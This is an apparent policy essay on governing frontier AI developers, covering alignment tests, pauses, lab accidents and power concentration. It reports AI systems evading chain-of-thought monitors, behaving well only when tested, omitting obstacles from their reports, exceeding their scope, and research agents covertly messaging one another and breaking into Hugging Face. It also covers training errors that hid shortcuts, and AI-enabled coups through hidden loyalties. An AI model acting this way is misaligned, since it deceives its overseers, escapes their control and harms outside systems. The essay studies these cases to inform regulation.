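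Rules on a few developers are a way to get the tax paid. Suppose a developer would earn V from a new system, aligning the system would cost a share τ of those earnings, and an unaligned version has a probability q of causing a disaster that wipes them out. The unaligned system is worth (1 − q)V to the developer and the aligned one (1 − τ)V, so a purely self-interested developer pays only if τ is less than q. If the disaster would also do harm D to everyone else, paying is better overall whenever

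τ < q(1 + D/V).

If q were 2% and D were ten times V (both invented figures), the developer would give up at most 2% of its earnings for alignment, although giving up as much as 22% would be worthwhile. A rule helps when alignment would take between 2% and 22% of earnings. If D were fifty times V, the worthwhile sacrifice would exceed 100% of earnings, so abandoning the system would be better than releasing it unaligned. Competition makes developers even less willing to pay for alignment, since customers can move to a rival that didn't spend the money.

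Making AI safer could slow a company down by more than a year. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which companies agree to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that would set each company back about 15 months. No company with a rival a few months behind would accept that delay alone. If a government required it of every serious competitor, they would all reach the same capabilities about 15 months later, in roughly the same order.

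Control over developers can make AI systems aligned only if there is a known way to align them, even an expensive one. Without one, a law that requires alignment amounts to a ban, and a company that doesn't want to stop will look for the easiest way to satisfy the law's wording.

### What passing a test is worth

An inspector can't read a model's aims from its weights, so in practice a law has to require that the model pass a test. Suppose a third of the models developers submit are misaligned, and that 80% of those fail the test while 90% of the aligned ones pass. Then 10% of the models that pass are misaligned, down from a third of those submitted.

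A test for misalignment can miss misaligned models in two ways. First, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well because of it. If misaligned models do this half the time, a test that would otherwise catch 80% of them catches only 40%. Second, a developer may adjust a model that fails and submit it again. If the adjustments change the model's performance on the test but not its goals, each attempt gives a misaligned model another chance to pass.

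| Share of passing models that are misaligned | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Models never recognise the test | 10% | 20% |
| Misaligned models recognise it half the time | 25% | 32% |

In the worst case, a regulator learns almost nothing from the test, because about a third of the models were misaligned to begin with. The table treats attempts as independent, and real adjustments may also fix the underlying problem. But a regulator would need more than the test result to know whether they had.

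### OpenAI's three Astra models

OpenAI's autumn 2026 models give the best public record of an alignment gate in use. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its model work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra, which it later judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. If such a model were misaligned, it could do serious damage even if no user meant harm.

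OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra respects limits. In one, an automatic reviewer had just refused to let the model take an action. The model could stop, look for a safer route, try much the same thing again, or exploit a badly configured system to get around the reviewer. It never tried to get around the reviewer. The other test used very hard or impossible hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems open to attack, to tempt the model to cheat. In runs where the task was to develop exploits, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked those systems 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model to date".

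A critical review on LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that some of this good behaviour may be a warning sign. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It could keep incriminating material out of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and could evade internal monitors in tests of sabotage. An aligned model would make no attempts to cheat, but nor would a misaligned model that could tell when someone was checking. The absence of cheating does rule out a model that cheats openly whenever it can, which GPT-5.6 Sol came close to being, but it is weak evidence for telling the other two apart.

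On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI saw high levels of deception, and that the model went beyond what people had asked without checking back.

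This worked as a release gate. Staff found a problem and OpenAI gave up a launch, even though it was preparing to sell shares and no law required it to stop. A legally required gate could hold a less willing company to the same standard. OpenAI could bear the loss partly because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. A company whose only competitive model had failed would have been under much more pressure to conclude that the model had passed.

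The same episode also suggests that alignment techniques are unreliable. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within authorised limits. Stricter standards might explain part of the difference in how it judged the two models, since the company had raised its alignment thresholds over the summer. Otherwise, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI couldn't reliably reproduce the previous model's behaviour in the next one.

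Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce it. These instructions are easy to add, but they treat one symptom in one product and reveal little about why the models leave such things out.

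The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This matters more than any single score because it moves the test towards the bottom row of the table, making the same pass mark weaker evidence of alignment than it was for GPT-6 Astra. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI kept adjusting the shelved model until it passed, but an outsider who sees one version fail and a later one pass can't tell whether the later version is better aligned or only better at the test.

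Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges the released model "pretty misaligned" and describes it as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted that. This is one commentator's impression, though Mowshowitz reports that most feedback from other users was also negative. At the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that there was more to do to make the models nice to work with, and promised to prioritize this in upcoming releases. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to fix alignment faults that customers notice. Rules can add more for faults that appear only when the model detects no monitoring, because customers can't push for those to be fixed.

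### Anthropic's evidence on what training achieves

Research from Anthropic offers some hope that the alignment tax can come down, because the training methods don't sound expensive. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test that put them in fictional dilemmas, although the training hadn't covered that situation. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should act and why) also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

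The researchers also tried training directly on cases like those in the test. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits did not. If a law required an alignment test, companies would have a strong incentive to train on similar cases. A regulator could keep some audits secret and replace them often. It would need only a few sets of auditors while there are only a few developers, but it would still rely on audits, which models are getting better at recognising.

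In December, Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside its models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May result that certain kinds of training carry over well in certain experiments. Researchers explaining their priorities have a reason to stress the problem they intend to work on, but a company that sells its models as trustworthy gains little by publishing such a statement, so I give it a good deal of weight.

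Developers have only partial methods for aligning AI systems. A government could require every leading company to use the ones that work, to test for alignment before internal use as well as before release, and to let outsiders audit the results. According to its *Safety Overview*, OpenAI has already introduced an alignment check that can block a model before staff use it. Such rules would probably reduce the risk of misalignment, but nobody can yet measure by how much. Slowing development is the remaining option for problems the methods miss.

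### When a delay helps

A delay leads to aligned AI systems only if people spend the added time on alignment work that succeeds. They must be able to do that work with the models they already have, and less careful developers must not take the lead in the meantime.

How a company uses a pause can matter more than how long the pause lasts. If a developer that uses 5% of its compute for alignment research stops capability work for three months and changes nothing else, it gains three months of alignment research at the usual rate. If it raises the share to 25% during the pause, it does as much computing on alignment in those three months as it would normally do in 15. Five times the compute won't produce five times the ideas, especially with the same few researchers, but the difference is still large.

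Delaying training also helps only if developers can finish the necessary safety work in that time. OpenAI stopped certain frontier training for two weeks in the summer after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and held back some larger runs until 28 August. It used the time to isolate its training systems, add monitoring, and strengthen its alignment training and thresholds. Much of this was engineering, and OpenAI could do a lot of it in a few weeks. OpenAI writes that such safeguards "cannot replace good alignment" as models grow more capable. Finding out why alignment training generalises poorly is research, and nobody knows whether it will take three months or ten years.

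Existing models are more useful for this research than they once were. The Astra models already evade monitors and leave out awkward facts, so researchers can study those failures without building anything stronger. *Teaching Claude Why* reports results from older models. However, some failures may appear only in systems more capable than today's, and a remedy that works on a model people can still outwit may not work on its successor. If so, a pause now would use up part of the lead before the most informative experiments were possible. But if developers wait for stronger models before pausing, the lead may be gone by then.

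Whether a leader stays ahead after a pause depends partly on how fast its rival moves in the meantime. If the leader is L months ahead and pauses for d months while the rival works at a fraction r of its usual speed, the remaining lead is L − rd months. A leader that is six months ahead and pauses for three keeps a three-month lead if its rival continues at its usual speed. It keeps a four-month lead if the rival had been getting a third of its progress by distilling the leader's newest models and loses that third during the pause.

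| Lead before a three-month pause | Rival's pace unchanged | Rival slows by a third | Rival slows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month behind | level | 0.5 months ahead |
| 4 months | 1 month ahead | 2 months ahead | 2.5 months ahead |
| 6 months | 3 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 4.5 months ahead |

Lifland and colleagues make a version of this argument for slowing American companies first. They argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. That seems right in direction, but the effect would probably come late in a pause, because the leader's existing models would stay on sale and a rival that hasn't caught up with them could keep learning from them. Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation, so r could be anywhere from close to 1 to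 much lower.

Open-weight models have trailed public closed models by roughly two to seven months, and the gap is somewhat larger when the leading developers' unreleased models are counted. Based on these figures, the United States could pause for about three months and keep its lead, perhaps more than once if the lead had time to recover, but it could not keep its lead if it paused alone for a year.

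Some of the gain may also be lost after the pause ends. If the labs' computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of the race, they end a three-month pause with 41% more computing power than they had at the start. Lifting the limit all at once would let them catch up on part of the progress they had postponed. A government could avoid this by relaxing the limit gradually.

### Proposals for slowing down

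In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals, Lifland and colleagues argue that the US government could begin to control the pace of its AI companies with almost no preparation. It would start with the crudest rule and move towards better ones that are harder to administer.

The crude rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, and would then replace it with a rule that allows training to resume.

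The next option divides each company's compute. For example, at least 70% would go to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, so they would instead check that the company published all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company has little reason to hide capability work in research that its competitors will read. But 5% is about eighty times the share at which Gan's formula yields the slow, coordinated pace, so development would slow much less under this rule than in that model's low-risk case.

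Alternatively, the government could limit which models a company may use to automate its research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow the cycle in which AI builds better AI, and would delay when a misaligned model becomes capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days has the same form, but it is shorter and applies only to much stronger models. If a lab finishes a stronger model every four months, a 90-day wait lets its researchers use the newest model for one month in four and the one before it the rest of the time. Under a nine-month wait, they never use either of the two newest. The shorter wait gives people time to examine a model before relying on it, which helps if the examination would reveal a problem. The longer wait also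 slows the research itself, and gives some protection even if the examination misses something.

Lifland and colleagues' preferred system would cap risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and the company would have to stay below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month. A company could then go faster when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose the safer and less efficient algorithms mentioned earlier. The example limit is far from strict, since 1% a month compounds to 11% a year and 45% over five years. The proposal also relies most heavily on the tests that have become less useful. If assessors can't tell whether a model is aligned or is only recognising tests, they can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 10%. Lifland and colleagues concede that the system needs more preparation, and that because risk estimates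 are subjective, it is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence, regards fundamental safety problems as unsolved. It wants governments to be able to take the more drastic step of shutting down dangerous AI development if they broadly agree to. One of its papers examines how inspectors could verify an international ban on frontier AI research. Another examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI.

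The team looks at research as well as training runs because a fixed cap on training runs becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a run of 10^25 operations two years from now would achieve what takes 3.6 × 10^26 today. A lasting halt therefore also has to limit research into better algorithms, which is much harder to inspect than training runs.

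| Proposal | Example limit | What an inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause (Lifland and colleagues) | All compute goes to customers | Whether any training continues |
| Compute shares (Lifland and colleagues) | 70% to customers, 25% to published safety work | How the company uses its chips, and what it publishes |
| Older models for research (Lifland and colleagues) | Nine months since training ended | Which models staff and agents use for AI research |
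| Waiting period (Amodei) | 60 to 90 days | The same, for much stronger models |
| Risk cap (Lifland and colleagues) | 1% existential risk a month | How dangerous the models are |
| International halt (Technical Governance Team) | No frontier research | Training and research in every country |

The right choice depends mostly on how far alignment research has to go. If present methods nearly work and mainly need checking, two or three months per model may be enough. If they need several more years of research, companies have to slow down for years, and the compute shares at least support the research during that time. If nobody knows how to begin, only a halt without an end date is adequate. I think the evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic best fits the middle case, which is worse than Amodei assumes in proposing a short wait.

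### The ability to build an uncontrollable model spreads

Pausing only the careful developers doesn't stop others from eventually building a dangerous model, as Pilz and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Even if the leading developers correctly judge that a certain kind of model would be uncontrollable and none of them deploys it, training keeps getting cheaper, so more people become able to make one and the chance that someone does rises. The leaders' restraint may even narrow their lead, because safety work takes effort away from staying ahead. They also couldn't count on stronger AI to defend everyone else, since they may be unable to control that AI either.

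The spread of the ability to build an uncontrollable model is in one respect worse than the spread of tools for misuse. A government can try to keep hacking tools from criminals, but someone who means no harm could build an uncontrollable model by mistake. If five developers could build the model and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 41%. With fifty developers it is 99.5%, though shared errors would lower both figures, as they do for misuse. The first developer to go ahead will tend to be the one who most underestimates the danger, and a background check wouldn't detect that overconfidence.

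Pilz and colleagues conclude that a coordinated pause probably works only while few developers have the dangerous capability. A long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and they doubt that even this would fully stop the capability from spreading. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a training run that needs 20,000 chips would need only 560 two years later, so inspectors would soon be looking for single rooms inside ordinary data centres.

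Supporters of a halt can fairly argue that two years is a long time in this field, though how much the delay helps depends on what alignment researchers produce in that time. They can also fairly argue that a ban on frontier research would slow the gains that make training cheaper, but this depends on whether inspectors can verify such a ban, which the Technical Governance Team is still investigating.

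The objection also shifts the priority in Christiano's distinction from paying the alignment tax to reducing it. A government can make five large companies pay a heavy tax, but it can't impose one on an unknown group with 560 rented chips. That group might use an alignment method if it were public and the tax were close to zero, because even a reckless developer would like a system that does what the developer wants. Over a long enough period, then, the most valuable use the leading companies could make of a delay is to reduce the tax and publish their methods. The rule that 25% of compute go to published safety research would help, although Lifland and colleagues propose publication mainly to make cheating harder. The rule would also give competitors any published results that make models more capable.

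## Does it prevent accidents inside the leading labs?

Restricting frontier AI to a few companies does little by itself to prevent frontier accidents, because those accidents happen first at the companies still allowed to build it. Denying criminals access to a model doesn't prevent accidents when the developer itself uses the model. Inspection inside the labs can help, but many rules apply only when a company releases a model, and an accident may happen before then.

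### Where an accident can happen

An accident can happen while a developer trains a model, while staff test it, while the company uses it internally, or after release. Chip controls, release reviews and inspections inside labs reach these stages to different degrees:

| Stage | Example of an accident | Chip controls | Release review | Inspection inside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A scoring error teaches a model to hide what it does | Limit who can train, and how much | Comes too late | Can check the code and stop the run |
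| Testing | A model gets out of its test environment | Almost no effect | Comes too late | Can check isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | A coding agent damages the company's own systems | Limit how many copies run | Comes too late, if at all | Can check permissions and logs |
| Release | A faulty model reaches every customer | Almost no effect | Can hold the model back | Can find the fault before launch |

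Chip controls mainly determine who can train a large model, and a company with plenty of chips can still make mistakes with them. Someone reviewing a model before release can ask how the developer trained and tested it, but the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks by then. If the company never plans to release the model, the reviewer won't see it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that build them. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers a lab has, so a model that can do some of their work may be worth more to the lab than to any customer. An internal model may have fewer safeguards than a released one and more access to the company's code and computers.

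In their main accident scenario, a company unknowingly uses a scheming system, meaning a misaligned one that hides its aims, for AI research. The system could then gain resources and influence its successors, and nobody outside the company would know it existed. They also worry that a company could accumulate power unseen.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, both passed and proposed. In most of them, a regulator could read the word "deploy" to include internal use, and some definitions include it explicitly. The gap therefore depends partly on how regulators interpret and enforce the law. Regulation in other industries already covers internal activity. For example, governments regulate laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens whether or not they sell anything. Their primer recommends that companies test for scheming before internal use, limit which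 staff can use the strongest systems, set up a body to oversee internal deployment, and tell the government what those systems can do.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) make a similar criticism of American policy in *The Next Mythos Moments*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. They argue that rules focused on deployment miss some of the most serious future risks, which might come from companies' internal use. They also warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials regulate whatever they happen to hear about and miss what developers conceal. For example, a lab might find that its next model could help people make biological weapons. If no law requires the lab to report this to the government, which has recently forced a competitor to withdraw a model, its executives have a reason to keep quiet. A harsh release rule without a duty to report could therefore leave officials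 knowing less about what happens inside labs.

### Google's training error

Some training uses a program to score a model's attempts and reinforces whatever scores well. Developers read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of trouble and generally try not to score it. Penalizing a model for writing about a shortcut can teach it to stop taking the shortcut, or to take it without writing about it.

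*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. The model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

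If the 26% is a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the run by that reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. One small run is weak evidence of how often Google's commercial models do the same, but it shows that a simple mistake can make a model harder to monitor while appearing to improve it.

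According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning, in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was at least the company's second independent incident of this kind. Redwood Research, the AI safety group that published the post, does not consider these errors typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company did not rely much on reading its models' reasoning. The group praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem.

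Chip controls would not have prevented these errors. An inspector with access to the training code could have caught them, but only if they knew to look for them. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew because the relevant benchmark did not exist when the model came out.

### The Hugging Face incident

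In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. AI agents running on these models found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. An internal team noticed instances of this in late May.

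On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but they decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The security team rebuilt it, but the people in charge did not know how much the agents had been communicating through it, and testing resumed.

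The test measured how well models could attack software, so OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse. It contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the problems came from agents that were stuck on those 198 tasks and looked for answers elsewhere. By 11 July they had broken into the production systems that run Hugging Face's service. Some agents recognised that this was out of bounds and declined to take part, but enough others continued for the break-in to go ahead.

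Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told the police, but did not yet know whose AI had attacked it. OpenAI identified the AI four days later.

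The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI withdrew the research model and paused some of its training. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

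A release review would not have prevented any of this. The model that drove the intrusion was never going to be released, and OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards of its public products to the test. When the company later tried the normal ChatGPT setup on the same kind of task, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had programs that monitor a model's reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

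That estimate is probably somewhat generous, since OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody responded adequately. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An outside inspector could check that every lab has such a rule and follows it.

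Google's mistake looks more serious after this incident. Monitors that read a model's reasoning might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but an error like Google's trains a model to leave out of its reasoning what those monitors look for. An accident in training could therefore prevent monitors from catching an accident in testing.

Safety rules can also create some of this danger. Testers have to remove some of a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do, so a law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will lead to more runs like OpenAI's. Developers can make the tests safer without requiring the model to refuse the task, by isolating them better and monitoring them throughout.

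METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a small example of inspection inside a lab. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the incident. They found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The team came after the harm and with OpenAI's consent, whereas preventing accidents would take permanent evaluators like those Amodei proposes.

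### Fewer sites, larger accidents

A government could also try to reduce accidents by letting fewer companies build frontier models. The expected harm per year is

number of sites × yearly accident rate per site × severity of an accident.

With ten sites, a 2% accident rate and a severity of 1, the expected harm is 0.20. With two sites, a 3% rate and a severity of 4, it is 0.24. All of these inputs are invented, and small changes to them reverse the result:

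| Sites | Yearly accident rate per site | Severity | Expected harm | Chance of at least one accident a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1 | 0.20 | 18.3% |
| 2 | 3% | 4 | 0.24 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 4 | 0.08 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3% | 10 | 0.60 | 5.9% |

The first two rows show that closing sites can make accidents much rarer and still increase the expected harm. The third row shows the expected harm if good inspection cut the accident rate to 1%.

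The very worst accidents may be equally severe however many sites there are. If one escaped system could permanently end human control, it would do so whether there were two sites or ten. Two sites would then be safer than ten unless the accident rate at each rose about fivefold. People who worry mainly about such a catastrophe therefore have a stronger case for closing sites than people who worry about serious accidents that society can recover from.

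Having fewer labs could raise or lower the accident rate. A regulator with a fixed budget can spend five times as much on each lab if there are two instead of ten, and a large company can afford better security than a small one. But the remaining labs may take over the work of the others. If accidents depend on the number of risky tests, and two labs run as many tests as ten did, the rate at each lab rises fivefold and closing the others prevents no accidents. Stronger models are also better at finding flaws in the systems meant to contain them.

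For minor accidents, 2% a year is far too low. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Counting OpenAI, three of roughly half a dozen frontier developers have had such accidents. The damage was limited, so the calculation should give these accidents a high rate and a low severity. We can't infer the rate of severe accidents from them, though the same weaknesses could lead to one.

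Accidents probably become more severe as AI development concentrates in fewer companies, because a larger company can run more copies of a stronger model and give them access to more valuable systems. The Hugging Face intrusion could have been much worse if the agents had altered popular models or datasets, because everyone who downloaded them would have received the altered version.

### Single points of failure

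A single point of failure is a part of a system whose breakdown brings down everything that depends on it. Concentration creates such points among both suppliers and users. OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in an outside supplier's software, and that supplier's other customers might have had the same flaws. Most frontier developers also depend on Nvidia's chips and a few large cloud companies, so one faulty component could affect several labs at once, however carefully each had worked.

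When users rely on fewer models, a fault is more likely to affect many of them at once. Suppose ten models each serve a tenth of all users, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of a serious fault. If two models with the same chance of a fault each serve half the users instead, the average share of users who experience a fault in a year is still 2%. But the chance that at least half of all users experience one in the same year rises from less than one in a million to about 4%. A society can cope much more easily with a few hospitals losing a system than with half of them losing it at once.

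This calculation assumes that models fail independently, but ten models trained with similar methods on similar data would not. The developer of a faulty closed model can also repair or withdraw it for everyone at once, which is impossible with an open-weight model. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that a chokepoint is brittle therefore applies to accidents too, although a chokepoint can also speed up recovery.

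Hugging Face discovered another weakness when it tried to analyse the intruder's records with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Hugging Face doesn't regard this as an argument against safeguards, and OpenAI has since given it trusted access to its models. But if the only suppliers had been a few closed developers with similar safeguards, Hugging Face would have had to ask for permission during the emergency.

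### What incident reports would have to record

Data from better incident reports could replace the invented numbers. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. But severe accidents are probably too rare for a regulator to estimate their rate by counting them. Even if each of six labs had a 9.5% chance of a severe accident every year, there would be a one in twenty chance that all six would go five years without one.

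A regulator would learn more from near misses. OpenAI had several before its agents reached Hugging Face, including the first unauthorised message on 12 May, internet access on 26 May, and the service failure on 4 July. The reports would need to include:

- Where the company trains, tests and uses frontier models, and how many hours their agents run. This has to cover models that the company never plans to release.
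- Every known case in which an agent exceeded its permissions, even if it did no harm, with the stage at which this happened and the safeguards that were switched off.
- How many outside systems and people each incident affected, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how long it took to stop. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the decision to start shutting down the tests.
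- Any supplier, software or training method involved, so that other labs can check for the same problem.

Labs also need to correct their first incident reports. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its test environment was highly isolated and that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. Five weeks later, it disclosed warning signs that staff had seen since May.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Full publication could reveal private data and working attack methods, so a confidential report to a regulator, with a public summary, seems safer. Under either rule, a lab that hardly monitors its tests will have few incidents to report, so the least careful lab could end up with the best record. To prevent this, each lab would also have to state what share of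 its agents' activity it monitors.

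## Who gains power when a few actors hold the chokepoints?

Inspections, release reviews and licences give somebody the power to stop an AI company, and whoever holds that power can use it for purposes other than safety. Controlling a few labs and suppliers therefore doesn't prevent power concentration and can make it worse, because it gives officials or favoured companies a tool that nobody else has. How much worse depends on who can overrule them.

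### Labs, governments and chip suppliers

Labs have the most direct power over the models. A lab decides what its models refuse to do, who may use them, and which versions to reserve for its own staff. A government can decide whether the lab may sell those models and enforce that decision through courts and police. A chip supplier decides which customers get scarce chips first.

Chip suppliers exert power slowly. Nvidia could hold back a developer by filling its orders last, but the chips it has already sold keep working, and it has no say in what customers train on them. TSMC and ASML also answer to the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands. Suppliers would become much more powerful if the law required chips that stop working unless their permission to run is regularly renewed. Whoever issued that permission could then shut down a data centre on another continent.

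Labs, governments and suppliers can restrain one another, but they can also become allies. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes officials who govern by controlling access to a few essential goods, granting it to allies as a reward and denying it to opponents. It argues that President Trump's June 2026 order on AI could suit both the White House and the leading labs. Under the order, the National Security Agency tests a model against a classified benchmark. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or say how long a model can stay within that circle. Treasury and other agencies write the detailed rules with AI developers, and the order gives no other group a role in writing them.

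This describes what the order permits, and the labs have since released several frontier models to the public. But a company that wants early access now has a reason to stay on good terms with both the lab and the administration.

### Why fewer projects concentrate power

Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, leave open whether a single merged Western AGI project would race less, but they expect a merger to concentrate power in several ways.

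A merger between AI labs removes the rivals best placed to expose wrongdoing. A rival lab's engineers can recognise a suspicious model, and the lab has a commercial reason to speak up. A journalist or a member of Congress may have the motive but not the expertise. Competition also gives each lab a reason to show customers that its models serve their interests and not only its own.

Outsiders would also get less access to strong models. A company with competitors has to sell its best products or lose customers, but a single project could keep its best models to itself. That would weaken everyone else relative to the project, including the courts, newspapers and opposition parties that might need strong AI to keep up with a government that has it.

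Finally, a single project would be closer to the government. The president's attention is limited, so with fewer projects, the president could be more involved in each. The project would gain state resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

A well-designed project could counter some of this. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and a law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought objects that such limits would be matters of policy, not "competitive survival", and so "easier to go back on". A government can repeal a rule it made for its own project more easily than a lab can get rid of its rivals.

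None of this has been measured, and the note is presented as rough. Its argument also concerns merging everything into one project, whereas most governance of a few actors would leave several labs in place. Still, a rule can have some of the same effects without a merger. If five labs need approval from one office before each release, they remain commercial rivals but depend on the same few officials and may hesitate to criticise them.

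### How a small group could use AI to seize power

The extreme case is a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone who builds the systems could give them a loyalty that stays hidden until the army or the civil service depends on them. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that helps with planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

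All three reduce the number of people whose help a coup needs. If each person a plan depends on has an independent 1% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that none of k people does so is 0.99^k. That is about 0.004% for 1,000 people, 37% for 100 and 90% for 10. Real conspirators choose their helpers, and one refusal may not stop them. But would-be dictators have always needed many people to cooperate, and AI workers could replace those people.

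Restricting access to a dangerous capability to prevent misuse can also make a coup easier. If only a few people have the capability, fewer people can refuse to take part, and fewer outsiders have the means to resist.

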